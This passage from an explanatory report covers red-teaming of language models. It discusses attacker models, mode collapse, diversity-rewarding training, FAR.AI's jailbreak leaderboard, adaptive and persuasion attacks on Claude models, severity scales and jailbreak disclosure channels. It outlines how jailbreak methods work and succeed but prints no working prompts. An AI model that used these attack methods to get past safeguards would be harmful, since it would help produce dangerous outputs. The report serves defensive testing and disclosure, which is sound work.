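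## Adversarial testing and how its findings reach developers

A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about, so someone has to find them first. Adversarial testing is the search for inputs that make a system fail. Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which testers act as attackers would and report what they find so the developer can fix it. People do some of this work by hand and automate some of it with attacker models, which are language models trained or instructed to write jailbreaks for other models.

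Attacker models tend to settle on a few tricks, a problem known as mode collapse. Even a good finding may not lead to a fix, because many developers give outsiders no proper way to report it.

### From discovery to retest

Suppose the company behind Marta's assistant hires a tester, who finds the same roundabout wording and gets the butler's name. An engineer there then has to reproduce the result. The wording works three times in ten, so if the engineer tries it three times, there is a 34% chance that every attempt fails and the report looks mistaken. Ten attempts reduce that chance to about 3%. The engineer also has to rule out faults elsewhere, such as the software bug that made one report on Anthropic's classifiers look like a universal jailbreak.

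The company next rates the severity by checking whether the wording works for other novels, how much skill it takes and whether strangers already have it. It then decides whether to release the fix immediately or with the next model. After the fix, testers send the original wording again, along with new variants and a batch of harmless questions. If the original wording used to work three times in ten, ten refusals in a row are good evidence that it has stopped working. But a variant that works once in a hundred tries would fail ten times in a row 90% of the time, so ten refusals are poor evidence that the fix blocks it.

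### What a clean test result means

If n independent attempts all fail, then with 95% confidence the success rate of such attempts is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n when n is large. Three hundred failures put the rate below 1%. But the calculation assumes that later attacks come from the same mix as the tests, and an attacker has every reason to try something else. Three hundred plain requests for the murderer's name would show that plain requests rarely work. They would reveal nothing about roundabout ones.

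CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, within six hours of starting. About two months later, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on the same model and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime. But both results could be right even if the weakness remained, because FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance, whereas a human red team can change its approach after every refusal.

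Adversarial testing may never be complete. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof concerns whether a jailbreak exists, and developers can still do a lot to make one take longer to find.

### Attacker models that repeat themselves

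Attacker models can send far more prompts than people can, which should help testers cover a wider range of attacks. However, developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each prompt that works. This can narrow the range of prompts they produce, for the same mathematical reason that it narrows the responses of chat assistants.

Suppose three kinds of question get Marta's assistant to name the murderer, with success rates of 90%, 80% and 50%, and an attacker model starts out equally likely to use each. If reward training with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 reaches its optimum, the attacker becomes about 22,000 times as likely to use the most successful kind as the second most successful. It then succeeds 90% of the time, but a developer who trained a patch on its output would see thousands of examples of one kind of question and almost none of the others. The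 assistant would still name the murderer for anyone who used those.

Attacker models can collapse into repeating the same prompt. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the part of the reward that encouraged variety, and 61 of 100 prompts sampled from one attacker were identical. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that existing methods that rewarded novelty still collapsed or failed to produce effective attacks.

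Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing as it happened. An attacker with 14 billion weights and a smaller defender trained against each other for 12 rounds. The attacker learned twice in each round, and the defender then learned to refuse some of the attacks that had worked. After each of the attacker's updates, Tava had it write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and calculated

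diversity retained = Σ_b d_b(trained) / Σ_b d_b(untrained)

where d_b is the average embedding distance between the attacks written for request b. A value of 1 means that the attacker is as varied as it was before training.

The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so the attackers lost a bit over a third of their variety. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original, untrained defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, which on its own would have looked like steady improvement.

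The loss of variety appeared late. None of the runs met Tava's criterion for a clear reduction after four or eight rounds, and in two of them variety first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66 times the starting level, so a shorter experiment might have found no problem. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the exact confidence intervals less trustworthy, and three runs on one pair of small models can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The measure also compares texts by embedding, so it may not separate changes of phrasing from changes of strategy.

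### Rewarding variety

Some remedies change the attacker's training objective. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. An attacker trained this way against Marta's assistant would ideally use the three kinds of question 41%, 36% and 23% of the time, so the developer would see plenty of examples of each.

In practice these attackers collapse too. The usual training method has to estimate the total reward of all possible prompts, and bad estimates make training unstable. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this estimate by comparing attacks in pairs. If one attack earns twice the reward of another, it should be twice as likely, and the total cancels out when the two are compared. The method also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise, and gives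 no reward for gibberish. The resulting attacker found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier method, and 92% of its attacks worked.

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) repeatedly patch the model under attack while training the attacker, so tricks the attacker has already found stop earning a reward. They then reset the attacker to its starting state, so it has to find different tricks. This added about 6% to the computation.

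Yun and colleagues also measured how well a patch works when its training data come from a narrow attacker, which is what matters most to a developer. They fine-tuned four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on prompts from different attackers and tested them against a range of attack methods.

| Source of the prompts used for the patch | Attacks blocked afterwards |
|---|---|
| No patch | 40% |
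| Attacker rewarded for success | 81% |
| Attacker also rewarded for novelty | 83% |
| GFlowNet attacker | 91% |
| GFlowNet attacker with repeated patching | 99.7% |

The 91% average concealed a large gap in the model's defences that only an attacker with more varied prompts could find. The attacker trained with repeated patching succeeded 31% of the time against a model patched with the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, while the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model patched with the other attacker's prompts. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the exact figures, because the models were small and a single automated classifier judged the responses. The 99.7% probably wouldn't carry over to a frontier system facing determined people.

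Other researchers reward variety directly, with good but uneven results. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, gave a bonus for variety only to attacks that worked, and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies on three frontier models as the strongest earlier methods did. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a similar bonus slightly lowered success on the kinds of request used in training and raised it on others. With some settings, though, training collapsed, and the researchers couldn't explain why. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes generating varied goals in one step and writing attacks for each goal in another.

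All of these methods make an attacker model sample more evenly from the tricks it can already produce. They are less likely to find a kind of attack that the model would never generate, which is one reason to keep people involved.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard takes a simpler approach to coverage. Timm and colleagues broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million valid attacks. They picked most of their test combinations at random, which keeps the tests from concentrating on one trick but wastes most of the attempts.

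Running every combination on all 360 test requests would have cost too much, so the researchers screened them in stages, separately for each model and domain. They first tried each combination on eight requests from a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on the domain's full set of 72, where they applied the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

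FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The July 2026 figures were about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok's weakest domain, cybersecurity, at $24. The search had found nothing for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for them this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

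The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, because the search found nothing. It doesn't show that $14,000 would be enough, or that the toolkit contains no universal jailbreak for these models. Even if a thousand randomly chosen combinations all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

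In a check against human labels for 600 responses, the automated evaluators missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. If they missed the same share for every technique, one that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, which is below the threshold, so some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. The evaluators also didn't check whether harmful answers were accurate, so some of the successes may have been of little use to an attacker.

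One experienced red-teamer put together the expert combinations, which were universal far more often than the random ones on the two weaker models. But the expert and random search did best in nearly the same domains, with a correlation of 0.93. The expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently, without finding new ones.

Newer models were not reliably better at resisting jailbreaks. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four domains. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* similarly reports that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

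The leaderboard's biggest gap is that it excludes adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt. FAR.AI left them out because running them across so many requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so the test omits the attacks that matter most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

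### Adaptive attacks on three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy and cybersecurity. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four found the response harmful.

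Fixed disguises, the closest match to FAR.AI's attacks, worked in at most 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Two other kinds of attack, both of which Franco ran on all three models, succeeded much more often. In adaptive search, the attacker model writes several versions of a prompt and keeps improving those that come closest to working. In persuasion, it rewrites the request once, without feedback, to make it sound more acceptable.

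| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that got any response | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Adaptive search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

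Fable 5 looks about twice as safe as Opus 4.8 overall, but against adaptive search, nearly all of its advantage came from returning an empty response more often. When the models answered, they gave harmful responses at about the same rate. The advantage is still real, because blocking a request protects the public. But it may come partly from guardrails, and it also means blocking some harmless requests, which Franco's test didn't measure.

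Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst. The regression was sharpest under persuasion, which succeeded about 18 times as often as it had on Fable 5. But adaptive search succeeded on about half as many child-safety requests as it had on Fable 5. On cybersecurity, the combined success rate of the attacks was about 1% or less for both Fable models, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. That fits Anthropic's emphasis on cyber safeguards, though the study can't separate the effects of training and filters.

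The ranking is uncertain partly because Franco tested Fable 5.1 months after the others, with a newer attacker model that may have been more persuasive, and didn't rerun Fable 5 with it. The order also depends on how strict the judges are. Fable 5 was the safest at every setting, but if two votes out of five were enough, Opus 4.8 would come out slightly worse than Fable 5.1. People read only a small sample of the responses. Franco also notes that the study doesn't model all the protections of a deployed product, such as account monitoring, so attacks should succeed less often in real use.

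None of these attacks was a universal jailbreak. The attacker wrote new prompts for each request, and even the best method worked on less than a tenth of the requests. As in Feng and colleagues' experiments, the success rate is for a method of attack, so it doesn't show whether someone could copy a single prompt into a new session and have it work.

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 since June 2026. According to CNAS's summary of Anthropic's documentation, the UK institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. This is strong evidence that skilled testers could get past the safeguards, but CNAS doesn't call the jailbreak universal. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, also claimed success, which Resilient Cyber describes as alleged. To confirm a universal jailbreak, an independent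 tester would need to rerun the technique on many requests, and the people best placed to do that are often bound by nondisclosure agreements.

### Rating severity

The dispute that led to the suspension of Fable 5 was largely about how serious one jailbreak was. Soon after the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with other companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

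Its four axes are breadth, discoverability, ease of weaponization and capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

Repeatability counts toward ease of weaponization. In an earlier outline of the criteria, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, a jailbreak scores low if it needs many retries and high if it works on the first or second try. Marta's wording works within two tries 51% of the time, so it would presumably fall in the middle.

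Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that led a model to find the same flaw today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

The same reasoning applies to Amazon's report. If less capable models could identify the same flaws, as Anthropic found, the capability gain was about zero and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, however easily it spread. If the government was right that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's abilities, the gain was large. A shared scale would have narrowed the disagreement to the size of the gain, which someone could have tested in an afternoon.

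If severity is measured against a baseline that includes other companies' models, one developer's weak safeguards lower the measured severity of a jailbreak of another's model. This accurately reflects what an attacker gains, but it also means that every company's jailbreaks look less serious as the industry's worst safeguards get worse.

Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that a jailbreak score could mislead in the same way as a score from CVSS, the system for rating ordinary software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its scale. For years organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although a basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system matters. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since dropped deadlines based on these scores. Similarly, a jailbreak technique that embarrasses a company when used on its customer-service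 chatbot could be disastrous on a model that controls its servers.

Resilient Cyber also objects to the scale's ownership, because the companies that wrote it would be grading flaws in their own products. It would prefer the work to be merged with a scoring system from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The writer is a founding member of that OWASP project and so isn't neutral, but the companies' conflict of interest is still real.

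CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three roughly match Anthropic's. Depth, which has no direct counterpart, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also over a conversation or a long autonomous task. It seems worth including because a model that refuses halfway through a long attack is much less useful to the attacker.

### Bug bounties and government testers

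Several kinds of outside groups test frontier models. CNAS notes that developers work with the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that checked Fable 5's new safeguards. These bodies can test a model before release, when the developer can still change it without disrupting customers. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* said his team had worked with most of the frontier labs over two years.

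Other researchers have to rely on whatever programme the developer offers. In August 2026, AI Frontiers published an article on the options by Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, and the researcher who tested one template on 23 models. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade that the company assigns under unpublished criteria. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even ones it has already fixed.

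Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the programme after the government's intervention. The risk of lasting harm from a leaked answer may be a better reason for some of the secrecy in biology, but it only justifies withholding the harmful details, not the fact that a jailbreak exists.

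Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. The article disputes this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments show that a developer can quickly stop a known jailbreak and most of its close variants, though the underlying weakness may indeed take years to remove. The feedback buttons are little use for either task, because they give users no space to describe a method and Google doesn't promise to reply.

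### When one jailbreak affects many companies

The researcher behind the 23-model test began reporting the template to developers in September 2025. There was no single place to report it, so he contacted each company separately, using personal contacts where there was no official channel. In October he emailed SpaceXAI's safety address with screenshots of several very harmful answers, including partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

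Some developers fixed the weakness, while others released new frontier models that still had it. Later Grok models resisted the template much better than Grok models did in autumn 2025, so SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without saying so. But an outsider can't tell whether the report led to the improvement or whether anyone read it.

Non-disclosure agreements make it harder to deal with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. These are among the most dangerous jailbreaks, but a researcher who reports one through a company's bounty may have no clear right to warn the other companies. The researcher can instead keep quiet or publish, but publishing gives attackers the jailbreak before any company has a patch.

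Companies may also avoid replying because a written record of a known risk could later help people who sue them for negligence, according to legal scholars cited in the AI Frontiers article. The article has only circumstantial evidence that this explains any particular failure to reply, and having too few staff to handle reports would have the same effect. Researchers also face legal risks, because looking for harmful outputs breaks most developers' terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of legal protection for outside testers as one of three main obstacles, along with too little reporting infrastructure and no established culture of reporting.

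### Proposed reforms

The researcher and Gleave want developers to make four changes at once. Non-disclosure agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements should also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Developers should publish their severity criteria, accept reports all year and for every serious kind of harm, and regularly share data on jailbreaks and fixes with one another.

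For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect reports, grade them against a common standard and notify every affected company at once. Researchers would delay publication for a limited period, then receive credit and a payment funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. The proposal is based on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Gleave's organisation does this kind of testing professionally and might benefit from such a system, but anyone can check the problems the proposal is meant to address.

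CNAS would give government the central role. It recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The two agencies would also run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it. The response would depend on the rating and could range from a simple patch, through checks on users' identity, to shutting off public access.

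The plans could work together, but they create different incentives. A company might hesitate to pass a jailbreak to an agency that can take its product off the market, especially after June 2026. An independent clearinghouse avoids that problem but can't force anyone to act. Either body would hold working jailbreaks for many models, so it would be a target for theft.

A small part of this system already exists. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, present FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that turns one form with six required fields into a report for every affected developer, coordinator and database. They had surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that each required different information under different rules, so reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But when FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, only a few organisations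 had agreed to receive its reports, so a researcher with a jailbreak that worked on many companies' models would still have had to write to most of them one by one.
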